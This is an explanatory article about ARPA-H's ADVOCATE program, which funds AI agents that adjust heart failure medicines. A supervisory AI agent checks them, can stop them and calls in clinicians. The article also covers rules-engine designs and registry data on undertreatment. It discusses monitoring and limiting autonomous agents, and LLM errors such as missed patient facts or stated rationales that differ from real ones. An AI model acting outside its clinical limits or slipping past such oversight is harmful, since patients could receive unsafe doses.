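# ADVOCATE: the ARPA-H program to build an FDA-authorized AI agent for heart failure care

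## What ARPA-H announced and the disease it chose

ADVOCATE (Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation) is a United States government program to develop an artificial intelligence (AI) system that manages patients' heart failure between clinic visits. In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs, or pumps enough only at abnormally high pressure. The system would talk with patients, read their health records and home measurements, and change their medicines, sometimes without a clinician's prior approval. A second AI system would monitor the first.

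The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) opened the program to proposals on January 13, 2026 and named six winning teams on September 9. It wants a product to be authorized by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices. The program has no clinical results yet.

### Agents and autonomous action

These systems run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. This training enables them to converse, summarize medical records and reason in words. They can also state falsehoods fluently, and they may answer the same question differently on two occasions. ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), excluded building such a model from scratch, so the teams start from existing models.

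An LLM on its own produces only text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software, such as a records search, a clinic's calendar or a prescription order form, and letting it work in a loop. It reads the situation, chooses a step, carries it out, and uses the result to choose the next one. When ARPA-H announced the program in January, it defined agentic AI as systems that can "act independently to achieve pre-determined goals with minimal human oversight."

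ADVOCATE calls for two agents. The patient-facing agent proposes or carries out care. According to the program's web page, ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, it should adjust appointments, medications, diet and exercise by itself. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, describes its scope more concretely as the tasks a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as working out whether a patient is in heart failure or raising a dose. The supervisory agent checks the patient-facing agent's work and can stop it or call in a clinician.

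The agent's action is "autonomous" if a doctor doesn't have to approve it first. Suppose a patient's blood pressure and latest blood test leave room for a higher dose of a heart medicine. The agent acts autonomously if it sends the new prescription to the pharmacy and the doctor reads about it afterwards. If it only drafts the prescription for a doctor to approve, it is assisting the doctor. Clinicians still have a role when the agent acts autonomously. Under ARPA-H's plan, a doctor first "prescribes" the agent to the patient, and the health system decides beforehand which actions the agent may take and which it must hand to a human, known as an escalation.

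ARPA-H wants the agents to have a lot of autonomy. Its solicitation says the supervisory agent should move beyond the current arrangement, in which clinicians review and approve an AI's proposals before anyone acts on them. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells applicants that "more automation is preferred" for both agents. The health systems testing the agents sound more cautious. Kaiser Permanente, one of the winners, plans to bring them into its clinics "with appropriate cardiologist oversight" and describes them as assisting patients and physicians with treatment decisions. Since each health system sets the limits for the agents it deploys, patients could get much less autonomous care than ARPA-H intends. Some doctors would welcome that. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in January that autonomous heart care "without clear physician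 oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety," as Fierce Healthcare reported.

### How ARPA-H pays for research

ARPA-H is a research funding agency within the Department of Health and Human Services. Congress created it in 2022 on the model of DARPA, the defense research agency. It works much as DARPA does: a program manager picks a problem, hires outside teams to work on it and stops funding approaches that fall short.

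ARPA-H chose to fund ADVOCATE through Other Transaction agreements, which it distinguishes from grants, cooperative agreements and procurement contracts. These agreements are flexible because the two sides negotiate most of the terms, and applicants could return ARPA-H's sample agreement with their own changes marked on it. According to ARPA-H, the health systems are paid for meeting milestones, which include sharing data, lending expertise and working with the developers. An award of "up to" some amount is therefore the most a team can receive. Endovascular Today describes the same arrangement in another ARPA-H program, on robots for treating strokes, where each team's funding depends on meeting research milestones.

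The agreements also begin with a one-year base period, followed by two stages at the government's option. ARPA-H plans to drop some developers after the first year and again after the second, based on test results, product quality and available funding. The remaining developers' agents then go into trials with patients at the partner health systems.

Three companies are competing to build the patient-facing agent, but only Stanford University is building a supervisory agent. In the solicitation, ARPA-H expected to make cuts in both groups, but if it drops Stanford, it has no other team building a supervisory agent. Warraich expected the supervisory agent to be the harder of the two to develop.

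### From nearly 300 ideas to six teams

Warraich came up with the program in August 2024 while advising the FDA commissioner on chronic disease, according to Forbes' *Why The Federal Government Wants Agentic AI To Treat Heart Failure* (2026). By this year, the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. Warraich told the magazine that all of them are predictive tools, which doctors use mainly for diagnosis, and that none is an agent that provides care.

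In its January 13 call, ARPA-H asked teams for a "solution summary", a preliminary outline of their idea, by February 27 and a full proposal by April 1. The American Hospital Association (2026) linked the program to the AI action plan that the White House had issued the previous July. Forbes counted nearly 300 solution summaries by the end of March. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* described a pilot in which LLM tools would organize and condense the summaries for reviewers, while human experts would make every decision.

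While the call was open, ARPA-H also narrowed the program. The January solicitation covered people with heart failure and heart attack survivors, and called for an agent that could manage prescriptions for high blood pressure, high cholesterol and atrial fibrillation (a common disturbance of heart rhythm). Giacomo Apadula, who runs a consultancy for companies seeking federal money, writes in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* that the solicitation's second amendment removed the requirements for heart attack survivors and for chronic cardiovascular disease in general, leaving a patient-facing agent for heart failure alone. The same amendment made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in judging proposals for both agents. In its list of answers, ARPA-H gives the target population as people with heart failure, but an older answer still includes heart attack patients. ARPA-H's estimate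 of annual savings fell from $55 billion in January to $28 billion in September, when the estimate covered heart failure only.

Warraich picked one disease because of how the FDA regulates devices. A company seeking authorization has to state what its product does and for which patients, and the agency weighs the evidence for that intended use. "The FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor," Warraich told Fierce Healthcare, but it can authorize a technology that improves outcomes for people with heart failure. Warraich also wanted a use that was plainly risky, because it is often unclear whether the FDA regulates low-risk health software, while a system that changes heart medicines clearly falls under its authority. This gives ARPA-H and the FDA a specific case for working out what data regulators need from generative AI and how to oversee it after it goes on sale.

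ARPA-H had planned to choose its teams in June but announced them on September 9, under a headline about "the world's first bid" to build an FDA-authorized clinical AI for cardiovascular care.

ARPA-H's announcement also called ADVOCATE a four-year program, while the January solicitation gives 39 months, divided into two 12-month stages and one 15-month stage. Two days after the announcement, *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) still gave 39 months. Both may describe the same schedule, since the solicitation's timeline runs into the first quarter of a fourth year. A 39-month program starting in September 2026 would end in December 2029. ARPA-H requires the companies to submit their FDA application within 24 months of the award.

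### The money and the teams

ARPA-H says it will commit up to $33.7 million in the first year of the $62.7 million program. More than half the money therefore falls in the first year, when every team is still taking part, which fits a plan to drop some of them later.

The agency's announcement does not break down the total by team. Tempus (2026) reports an award of up to $9.5 million, and Kaiser Permanente reports one of up to $16 million over three years. A trade press article, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), puts UpDoc's award at up to $9.2 million. These three maximums add up to $34.7 million. If the program total covers all the teams and the evaluator, about $28 million remains for the other three teams and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which ARPA-H hired to test the agents independently.

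| Organization | Job in the program | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Patient-facing agent | Not stated |
| Tempus AI | Patient-facing agent | Up to $9.5 million |
| UpDoc | Patient-facing agent | Up to $9.2 million (trade press) |
| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | Not stated |
| Duke University | Testing across five health systems and rural sites | Not stated |
| Kaiser Permanente | Deployment and trials across 21 medical centers | Up to $16 million |
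| Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | Independent evaluator | Not stated |

Duke leads a large consortium. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* lists health systems including Ohio State, Baylor Scott & White, Ochsner and MedStar-Georgetown, along with Amazon's cloud business and North Carolina's health department. The American Heart Association is also a partner, and its patient registries will supply benchmarks for judging the agents. The association's president, Manesh Patel, heads the consortium. The association first publicly supported ADVOCATE while the call was open, and it now does so as a participant.

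### Heart failure and its medicines

Tempus estimates that more than 6 million Americans have heart failure and that nearly half of them die within five years of diagnosis. Atman Health puts the number with heart failure at about 7.7 million.

Heart failure usually involves the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body. When it pumps too little, the body reacts as though it had lost blood. Hormones tighten the blood vessels and make the heart beat faster, and the kidneys retain salt and water. This helps for a while, but over months and years it weakens the heart. The extra fluid backs up into the lungs and legs, so patients become breathless, swell at the ankles and gain weight within days.

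Doctors classify heart failure by ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. A healthy heart ejects somewhat more than half. In heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, the muscle squeezes weakly and ejects 40 percent or less. In heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, the ventricle squeezes well enough to eject 50 percent or more, but it has typically grown stiff and fills poorly. Patients in between have a "mildly reduced" ejection fraction. ARPA-H wants agents that can care for patients with both the reduced and the preserved types.

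For the reduced type, large trials have established four classes of medicine, which patients take together. Most block the body's harmful reaction to heart failure.

| Class | What it does | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Renin-angiotensin inhibitors (such as enalapril or sacubitril/valsartan) | Relax blood vessels and reduce salt retention | Low blood pressure, high potassium, worsening kidney function |
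| Beta-blockers (such as carvedilol) | Shield the heart from adrenaline | Slow pulse, low blood pressure, fluid build-up early on |
| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists (such as spironolactone) | Block aldosterone, a salt-retaining hormone | High potassium, worsening kidney function |
| SGLT2 inhibitors (such as dapagliflozin) | Make the kidneys pass more sugar and salt into the urine | Fluid loss, genital infections |

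Many patients also take a diuretic, which drains excess fluid and relieves the symptoms.

SGLT2 inhibitors have a single standard dose for heart failure. The other drugs generally start at a low dose that is raised in steps, called titration, because a full dose on the first day could make a patient faint or suddenly worsen the heart failure. A patient typically starts carvedilol at 3.125 milligrams twice a day. If the patient tolerates it, the dose doubles about every two weeks, to 6.25, 12.5 and then 25 milligrams. Those three increases take at least six weeks for one drug, with a decision at every step. Reaching the target dose matters because the trials that showed these drugs prolong life aimed for such doses.

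High potassium is the most dangerous problem to check for. The heart needs potassium in the blood to stay within a narrow range, roughly 3.5 to 5 millimoles per liter, to keep its rhythm, and the kidneys remove the excess. Renin-angiotensin inhibitors and spironolactone both make the kidneys retain potassium, so taking them together can raise the level, especially quickly in someone whose kidneys already work badly. Doctors usually reduce or pause a drug when the level rises above about 5.5, and a much higher level can stop the heart. They therefore repeat the blood test soon after starting spironolactone or raising its dose, often within a week.

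Kidney function and blood pressure leave more room for judgment. Renin-angiotensin inhibitors lower the pressure inside the kidneys' filters, so a blood test will often show slightly worse kidney function after a dose increase. Doctors expect a small decline and continue treatment, but a large one calls for a lower dose or a search for another cause, such as too much diuretic. Low blood pressure may be harmless in a patient who feels well but a reason to stop in one who gets dizzy on standing, and the only way to find out is to ask. An agent can be too aggressive or too cautious. Rahul Deo, a physician and co-founder of Atman Health, warned that a single wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or a disturbed heart rhythm, as Hodson reported. Backing off at every slightly abnormal result also does harm, though less visibly, because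 it leaves the patient on doses too small to give the full benefit.

All this takes repeated contact over months with someone who can prescribe, and ARPA-H justifies the program by arguing that too few such people are within patients' reach. Hodson cites a 2024 analysis in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* that found no practicing cardiologist in 1,454 of the country's 3,143 counties.

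The company's statement describes the four classes as the treatment for heart failure in general, but they are the established treatment only for the reduced type. In the preserved type, SGLT2 inhibitors also reduce hospitalizations, and trial evidence supports finerenone, a newer relative of spironolactone. However, no trial has established the full four-drug regimen for the preserved type, and beta-blockers have no proven benefit for the condition itself. An agent for both types has to identify which one a patient has before it proposes anything, and it has far fewer proven steps to follow for the preserved type.

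## How the three patient-facing systems are meant to work

Atman Health, Tempus and UpDoc are building to the same requirements, but they give the LLM different amounts of responsibility. Atman and UpDoc put a rules engine between the LLM and the patient's medicines. A rules engine is ordinary software that applies written clinical rules and always gives the same output for the same input. Tempus has not disclosed what will determine doses in its system.

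### What the agent has to do

Once a primary care doctor or cardiologist prescribes the agent, ARPA-H wants it to look after the patient continuously outside the hospital. The patient can reach it by app, secure website, phone call or text message, and it has to handle speech, writing, pictures and video. It also uses the patient's health records and data from home or wearable devices that report weight, blood pressure, heart rate, activity, blood sugar or the heart's electrical signal. It should find the relevant data within a tenth of a second, fast enough for a live conversation.

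Hospitals buy their record software from different vendors, and a patient who has used three hospitals may have three medicine lists that disagree. The agent therefore has to pick out the relevant entries, remove duplicates and convert the rest to a common format before it can reason about them.

It then has to suggest what may be causing a symptom, recommend treatment, and pass urgent problems to the right member of the clinical team. ARPA-H's January launch statement also lists writing and modifying prescriptions among the agent's functions. Health systems must require a clinician's approval in "high-risk scenarios", but the solicitation leaves them to define the term. Because spironolactone can raise potassium to dangerous levels, a hospital could reasonably include every increase in the drug, or only increases for patients with poor kidney function.

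The FDA would regulate only some of these functions as a medical device. ARPA-H classes managing prescription orders and changing existing prescriptions as device functions, and nutrition support, virtual physical therapy, help with navigating the health system and "medication management" as non-device functions. The solicitation doesn't define medication management, but since dose changes are device functions, the term presumably means tasks such as reminders and refills. The patient talks to a single agent and has no reason to notice which kind of function is running, but something the patient mentions during diet advice can make a dose increase dangerous.

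The teams adapt existing LLMs, which they can train further on clinical guidelines, doctor-patient conversations, and records from the partner health systems. UpDoc has Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA as partners, according to Pennic. The patient-facing agent must let the supervisory agent monitor and control it.

In its answers to applicants, ARPA-H invited them to propose their own safety cases and formal methods rather than dictating how to make the systems safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification. Engineers can apply them far more easily to a set of written rules than to an LLM, whose behavior depends on billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand.

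The solicitation describes agents that use LLM reasoning to pick up the nuances of a patient's condition and adjust treatment, but Atman and UpDoc won their awards with designs that give the LLM a smaller role.

### Where each system decides on a dose

Atman's LLM interprets the patient's records and talks with the patient by telephone and chat. A separate rules engine makes the clinical decisions. Hodson reports that, by the company's count, the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of a medicine with a condition it treats, 6,900 titration profiles and over 100 "symptom triage flows".

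Atman has not published the rules, but a titration profile probably sets out a drug's starting dose, the dose steps, the wait between them and the target dose. A triage flow would probably list what to ask about a symptom such as dizziness and how urgently to respond to each answer. The engine checks for criteria that exclude a patient from a drug before it proposes any medicine. For example, someone who has had angioedema, a dangerous swelling of the face and throat, should not take sacubitril/valsartan.

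The counts measure the rulebook's size, but not whether its rules are correct or how often they fail to cover a patient. The four main classes of heart failure medicine contain a few dozen drugs at most, so much of the list of 9,600 pairings must concern other conditions.

For every recommendation, the engine records the logic that produced it, the supporting evidence and a hazard rating under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. A doctor who disagrees with a dose can look up which criteria the patient met. ARPA-H's *Safety-First Autonomous Cardiovascular Care*, the award record, calls the design a "Hybrid Deterministic-Agentic Architecture", where "deterministic" refers to the engine's repeatable output. The system also adapts its questions to each patient as it goes, choosing those most likely to be useful. ARPA-H does not explain whether the LLM or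 the engine chooses them. Before applying to the FDA, Atman plans to run the system in shadow mode at one medical center, recording its proposals on real cases without acting on them.

UpDoc also separates conversation from clinical authority. According to ARPA-H, a rules system built by clinicians checks every action the agent proposes against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, a primary care doctor, explained the physician's part using diabetes as an example. He prescribes a treatment plan for the next six to 12 months, rather than prescribing an amount of insulin and seeing the patient three months later. The agent calls or messages the patient and adjusts the dose within that plan. "I've neatly bounded what it's allowed to do," Vakili said, adding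 that physicians still double-check the system.

In heart failure, such a plan might allow the agent to raise the carvedilol dose every two weeks, up to 25 milligrams twice a day, as long as the patient's pulse stays above 55 beats per minute and there is no new swelling. The doctor makes the medical judgment when setting up the plan, and the agent applies it each time an increase is due.

The best public evidence of how UpDoc builds software is its insulin product, which the FDA describes as having a "Conversation Service" separate from a "Clinical Service". Yujan Shrestha, who writes for a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, examined the regulatory record and UpDoc's patents. Shrestha concludes in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the conversational layer probably turns the patient's words into structured facts, and conventional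 software then computes the dose from the doctor's settings.

UpDoc's heart failure agent may not work the same way. A system that "validates every proposed action" could be checking doses computed by other rules or doses suggested by an LLM. If an LLM suggests the doses, the rules can block an excessive dose but can't catch a missed increase, because there is no proposal to check. Patients could then stay on low doses without any rule having failed. Atman's engine makes the proposals itself, so it could review every patient's data each week and list who is due for an increase.

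UpDoc calls the core of its platform "UpDoc Clinical Intelligence" and describes it in Cathay Innovation's *UpDoc debuts first FDA cleared clinical AI platform* as "a proprietary orchestration and safety architecture". Regulators and hospitals may get to inspect the rules in such an architecture, but outside researchers might not.

Tempus is building on Olivia, an app patients already use to gather and organize their medical history from different sources. ARPA-H says the company will add continuous monitoring, with "deeper clinical analysis" when the system detects a meaningful change in the patient's health. Tempus says the monitoring will cover health records and home devices such as heart rate monitors. Its agent would manage symptoms, medications, virtual rehabilitation and scheduling, and log its actions in the patient's record. The company will also use Tempus Next, software that looks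 for gaps in patients' care and has screened more than 2.7 million cardiology patients.

Running a light check all the time and a heavier analysis only when needed saves computing power, but the heavier analysis helps only if something triggers it. A home monitor can pick up a racing heart or, with a scale, a sudden gain in weight. It can't measure potassium, which requires a blood test and can rise to a dangerous level while the patient feels well. Tempus would need another trigger, such as blood tests scheduled after each dose increase.

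Tempus does not say who or what decides the dose. In its statement, the company promises an agent that will work with full autonomy as part of the clinical team, but doesn't mention a rules engine or limits that a physician sets beforehand. An LLM might choose the dose, or Tempus might use written rules much as Atman does. The company also doesn't say what counts as a meaningful change. It will have to settle these questions for the FDA, but for now an outsider can't tell how much Tempus's design differs from the other two.

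### A dose increase, step by step

A hypothetical example shows what a rules-engine design has to do. Its rules and thresholds are simplified and do not come from any of the companies.

A 68-year-old woman has heart failure with an ejection fraction of 32 percent. She takes all four classes of medicine, including spironolactone and a middle dose of sacubitril/valsartan. After three weeks on that dose, she is due to move up to the full dose, so the agent phones her. She tells it she's fine, just a bit woozy when she gets out of bed. She is also pleased that she has switched from ordinary salt to the low-sodium kind her sister uses.

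Low-sodium salts often replace some or all of the sodium chloride with potassium chloride. A quarter teaspoon of pure potassium chloride product contains roughly 600 milligrams of potassium, nearly a quarter of what a woman needs in a day. Two of her medicines already tend to raise her potassium, and the salt substitute adds to that.

The LLM has to record "woozy when she gets out of bed" as dizziness on standing, even though she began by saying she was fine. It should ask when this started and whether she has fainted or fallen. The salt is harder to interpret because she never mentioned potassium. The LLM has to recognize that low-sodium salt may contain potassium, ask her to read out the label, and find out when she began using the salt. The engine uses that date to determine whether her last blood test still reflects what she is eating.

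She says she has been dizzy for four days but hasn't fallen or fainted. The label on the salt she has used for six days lists potassium chloride. The LLM enters these answers in fixed fields, and the engine combines them with her records and home readings.

| Fact | Where it comes from | Rule for raising the dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days on the present dose | Prescription record | At least 14 days since the last increase | Pass |
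| Systolic blood pressure (the upper number) averages 108 | Home cuff | At least 100 | Pass |
| Kidney filtration down 7 percent since the last increase | Blood test 9 days ago | Down less than 30 percent | Pass |
| Potassium 4.8 millimoles per liter | Blood test 9 days ago | No higher than 5.0, on a test from the past 30 days | Pass |
| Dizzy on standing for 4 days, no fall or faint | Conversation | No dizziness on standing | Hold |
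| Potassium chloride salt for 6 days | Conversation | No new source of potassium since the last blood test | Hold |

Her records and home readings alone would have qualified her for the higher dose, but two facts that came up in the conversation counted against it. The system therefore keeps her on the current dose, advises her to stop using the salt substitute, and orders a new test of potassium and kidney function within a day or two. It also asks her to measure her blood pressure sitting and then standing, and leaves a note for her clinician.

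The engine would have escalated immediately if she had fainted, because a faint could mean a dangerous heart rhythm. If the new blood test showed a potassium of 5.7, another rule would send the case that same day to a clinician, who would decide whether to reduce or pause the spironolactone. A more cautious hospital might have the agent escalate as soon as it learned of the salt.

### The same rules with one fact missing

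Suppose instead that the LLM records the dizziness but treats the new salt as an improvement in her diet, and sends nothing about it to the engine. The dizziness rule still keeps the dose unchanged. A week later she feels steady on her feet, her blood pressure is fine, and the agent runs the checks again. The potassium result of 4.8 is now 16 days old, within the 30 days the rule allows. Every check passes, and the engine raises her sacubitril/valsartan dose. By then her real potassium may be well above 5, and the higher dose can raise it further.

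None of the rules is wrong, and a cardiologist who believed the same facts could have made the same decision. The engine's log would also look correct, with evidence recorded for each check, so a reviewer would find the mistake only by going back to the phone call.

Shrestha identifies the LLM's errors in taking information from the patient as the main danger in UpDoc's insulin product. If conventional software computes the dose, the LLM is unlikely to invent one, but it may still misunderstand what the patient ate, miss a symptom of low blood sugar or record the wrong unit. Shrestha recommends that the system confirm facts with the patient, check units and formats automatically, and escalate when an answer is ambiguous.

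The woman's case suggests another safeguard. The engine could be set not to raise the dose until someone has answered yes or no to a question about salt substitutes and potassium supplements, so that a blank field counts as unknown rather than no. That would probably have caught the mistake. But heart failure has many such hazards, including over-the-counter painkillers that harm the kidneys and stomach bugs that cause dehydration. Asking about each one would make the phone call long, and patients might stop answering carefully. Atman's approach of asking only the most useful questions shortens the call, but it might leave out one that matters.

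The written record can also mislead the engine. hitdoc (2026), in the health information technology blog *The Feed*, argues that the data these agents will read are not yet trustworthy. According to the blog, many hospitals that use Epic, a widely used records system, have overlapping and contradictory definitions of which patients count as having a cardiovascular condition, and an agent would have to pick one. For example, a heart failure patient's ejection fraction may be 35 percent on an old scan and 52 percent on a recent one, after treatment. An engine that reads only the recent figure could mistake her for someone with the preserved type and leave her off medicines that are keeping her heart strong.

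### How much to leave to the model

Atman's founders favor rules because, they say, doctors can check them. Rahul Deo told Hodson that before a system makes these decisions alone, a physician must be able to ask what it checked and why, and whether it got the same answer every time. Rahul Patel, the chief executive, acknowledged that writing out cardiology as rules is "slower and less fashionable" than training an LLM, but argued that no one can let an LLM act autonomously "on reasoning nobody can examine."

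An LLM can produce reasons for a recommendation, but they may not be the ones that led to it. A rules engine logs the steps it actually took. If a potassium threshold turns out to be too high, the company can correct that rule, rerun old cases and find every patient the error affected. Retraining an LLM to fix the same error might change its answers to unrelated questions.

A rules engine is harder to understand as a whole than one rule at a time. The six checks in the woman's case can pass or fail in 64 combinations, and someone has to decide what should happen in each. A patient may be breathless and swollen, which calls for more diuretic, but also dizzy with low blood pressure, which calls for less. With 9,000 criteria, nobody can examine every combination. Atman's engine also can't guarantee Deo's "same answer every time" for the whole system, because the LLM may extract different facts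 from the same conversation if it reads it twice.

A rules engine also can't respond to a situation its writers never considered. Suppose a patient with perfect readings tells the agent that she is about to drink the preparation for tomorrow's colonoscopy. The preparation will make her lose a lot of fluid, so this is a bad time to raise the dose of a drug that lowers blood pressure and can strain the kidneys. A rules engine with no field for colonoscopies would raise the dose, while an LLM trained on a wide range of medical text could recognize the risk.

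The best argument for giving the LLM more authority is that Atman and UpDoc already depend on its clinical judgment. Recognizing that low-sodium salt may be dangerous for this woman takes medical reasoning that the rules can't provide. So even if the LLM never chooses a dose, developers have to show that it can identify the facts that matter. Once they have shown that, letting it weigh those facts too may add little risk.

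A cautious rules engine may also send too many cases to clinicians. If the agent escalates every unfamiliar case, many patients will wait for the same few cardiologists as before. The problem would be worst in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, where trials have established fewer steps to write as rules. ARPA-H similarly argues in its solicitation that more autonomous agents are more likely to have a large effect.

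Nobody can examine a cardiologist's reasoning in the way Patel demands, either. Hospitals trust doctors because of their training and results, and ARPA-H could judge an LLM by its results too. But testing is a weak way to rule out rare, serious errors. If an agent makes no such errors in 300 representative cases, its true error rate could still be about 1 in 100, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This uncertainty is a reason to keep hard limits on the most dangerous actions, such as raising spironolactone when potassium is already high. The same limitation applies to the LLM in Atman's design, since the company can only find out by testing how often the LLM misses something like the salt.

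Developers could also let the LLM stop any dose increase it flagged as potentially unsafe, or escalate it for review, while only the rules engine could approve an increase. This would include the increase before the colonoscopy. Taken literally, Patel's position rules this out, because Patel wants everything with a clinical consequence to happen inside the engine, and holding a dose has consequences. An LLM that stopped too many increases would leave patients on doses too low to protect them, so the developers would have to count unnecessary holds as errors, along with failures to stop unsafe increases.

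## Heart failure care without AI agents: patient registries and randomized trials

The 68-year-old woman in the example takes all four classes of heart failure medicine and is one step below a full dose of sacubitril/valsartan. Few American patients reach this level of treatment. Most of the evidence for this comes from registries, which record the care patients receive without trying to change it.

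CHAMP-HF, the best-known American registry, enrolled outpatients with a reduced ejection fraction from December 2015 to October 2017. *Medical Therapy for Heart Failure With Reduced Ejection Fraction* (2018) covers 3,518 of them, at 150 primary care and cardiology practices. The share of eligible patients without a prescription was 27 percent for renin-angiotensin inhibitors, 33 percent for beta-blockers, and 67 percent for mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists such as spironolactone.

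Greene, Fonarow and colleagues (2019), in *Titration of Medical Therapy for Heart Failure With Reduced Ejection Fraction*, followed 2,588 of the registry's patients for a year. The table compares their treatment at the start of that year with that of two newer groups. *Underutilization of Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Heart Failure With Reduced Ejection Fraction* describes 236 patients in rural Appalachia. *Contemporary medical therapy for heart failure across the ejection fraction spectrum* describes about 1,700 patients with reduced ejection fraction, enrolled at 32 Italian heart failure centers between 2022 and 2024. The percentages at target dose are out of all patients in each group, including those not taking the drug.

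| Class | CHAMP-HF: taking it | CHAMP-HF: at target dose | Appalachia: taking it | Appalachia: at target dose | Italian centers: taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renin-angiotensin inhibitor | 80% | 13% | 89% | 10% | 80% |
| Beta-blocker | 80% | 20% | 92% | 17% | 90% |
| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist | 34% | 25% | 41% | 31% | 72% |
| SGLT2 inhibitor | Not counted | Not counted | 44% | 43% | 69% |

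Judging by the newer groups, more patients now seem to get the drugs, but the doses look much the same. Patients on spironolactone or an SGLT2 inhibitor usually reach the target dose because they start at or near it. The other two classes need several dose increases, which most patients never get.

The American Heart Association's heart failure registry, Get With The Guidelines, collects data from hospital stays. These data can serve as benchmarks for the medicines patients go home with, but they are less useful for judging the months of titration that follow.

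### Where "about 1 percent" comes from

Atman Health says that in major registries only about 1 percent of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the foundational drug classes, as Hodson reported. The figure comes from the CHAMP-HF registry and is the share of patients eligible for a renin-angiotensin inhibitor, a beta-blocker and a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist who were taking target doses of all three at once. It excludes SGLT2 inhibitors because trials had not yet established them for heart failure when the registry was enrolling patients. It also excludes patients who have heart failure with preserved ejection fraction.

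The number is so low partly because it counts only patients who were at the target dose for all three drug classes. In the group that Greene and colleagues followed, 13, 20 and 25 percent of patients were at target for the three classes. If reaching the target for one class had no bearing on the others, about 0.7 percent of patients would be at target for all three. A larger share, 22 percent, were taking some dose of all three, both at the start and a year later.

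Newer data show a similar pattern for all four drug classes, although the numbers are small. Two of the 236 Appalachian patients (0.8 percent) were taking the full target dose of all four.

### Counties without a cardiologist

ARPA-H blames the shortage of specialists for much of this. In the agency's September announcement, Haider Warraich said that "too often the barrier isn't the medicine; it's access to a clinician." As evidence, the agency cites the same county analysis as Atman. Warraich was the senior author of that analysis, which came out in July 2024, a month before he came up with the program.

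Nearly half of all US counties, and 86 percent of rural ones, had no cardiologist, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Almost Half of US Counties Have No Cardiologists* (2024). Residents of counties without a cardiologist had an average round trip of 87 miles to the nearest one, compared with 16 miles elsewhere. They also had higher death rates from cardiovascular disease and lived about a year less on average.

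Counties vary widely in population, though, and those without a cardiologist are home to 22 million people, about one American in 15. These counties are also poorer, with more uninsured residents, fewer primary care clinicians and worse access to healthy food, so the analysis can't show how many of the extra deaths a cardiologist would have prevented. Warraich said at the time that cardiologists are not the only factor in patients' outcomes.

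The "about 1 percent" figure is even weaker evidence of a shortage, because everyone in CHAMP-HF already had a clinician. Practices enrolled their own patients, all of whom were taking at least one heart failure medicine. Over the next year, only 6 to 10 percent of patients started any given class of medicine or moved up a dose category. For each class, more than 80 percent had no change in treatment, and most of them were below the target dose.

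Patients are more likely to get the recommended drugs when they see a specialist. *Guideline-directed medical therapy for HFrEF*, a review, reports that 70.5 percent of CHAMP-HF patients in cardiology practices took a beta-blocker, compared with 42.3 percent in family and internal medicine practices. At the Italian centers, the share of patients with reduced ejection fraction taking all four drug classes rose from 47 to 64 percent after the first visit. But fewer than 60 percent of these patients were taking at least half the target dose when they enrolled, even though they were seeing specialists.

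ARPA-H's claim is more plausible if "access" means frequent contact with someone who will change the dose, because a patient can have a good cardiologist and still see them only twice a year.

### Why patients with a doctor stay on low doses

Low blood pressure is an obvious medical reason to keep a dose below target. *Target Doses of Heart Failure Medical Therapy and Blood Pressure* divided 3,095 CHAMP-HF patients into those with a systolic pressure below 110 and those at 110 or above. In the higher-pressure group, 19 percent were on the target dose of a beta-blocker and 12 percent on the target dose of an older renin-angiotensin inhibitor, compared with 17.5 and 6 percent in the lower-pressure group. Low pressure seems to hold some doses down, but 78 percent of the patients had pressures of 110 or above, and few of them reached the target doses either.

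In the registry, poor kidney function, older age and more severe symptoms were also associated with lower use or lower doses of the drugs. Yet fewer than 2 percent of patients had an absolute contraindication to one of the drug classes.

Side effects are harder to rule out as a reason for low doses. *Heart failure evidence update 2026* reports that, in one recent set of records, doctors cited intolerance for 23 to 32 percent of patients below their target dose, depending on the drug class. For another 62 to 65 percent, doctors recorded that titration was still under way. If those patients' doses rose as rarely as doses did in CHAMP-HF, many of them were not actually being titrated.

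The trials that originally tested these medicines suggest that many more patients could take full doses. Their protocols required doctors to keep raising the dose unless the patient couldn't tolerate it. Greene and colleagues point out that between 49 and 84 percent of patients reached the target dose in trials of older renin-angiotensin inhibitors, and 43 to 65 percent did in beta-blocker trials. Patients in ordinary clinics tend to be older and sicker, but Greene and colleagues doubt that this explains so large a gap. They attribute much of it to poor care and to clinical inertia, which means leaving treatment unchanged when guidelines call for a change and nothing rules it out.

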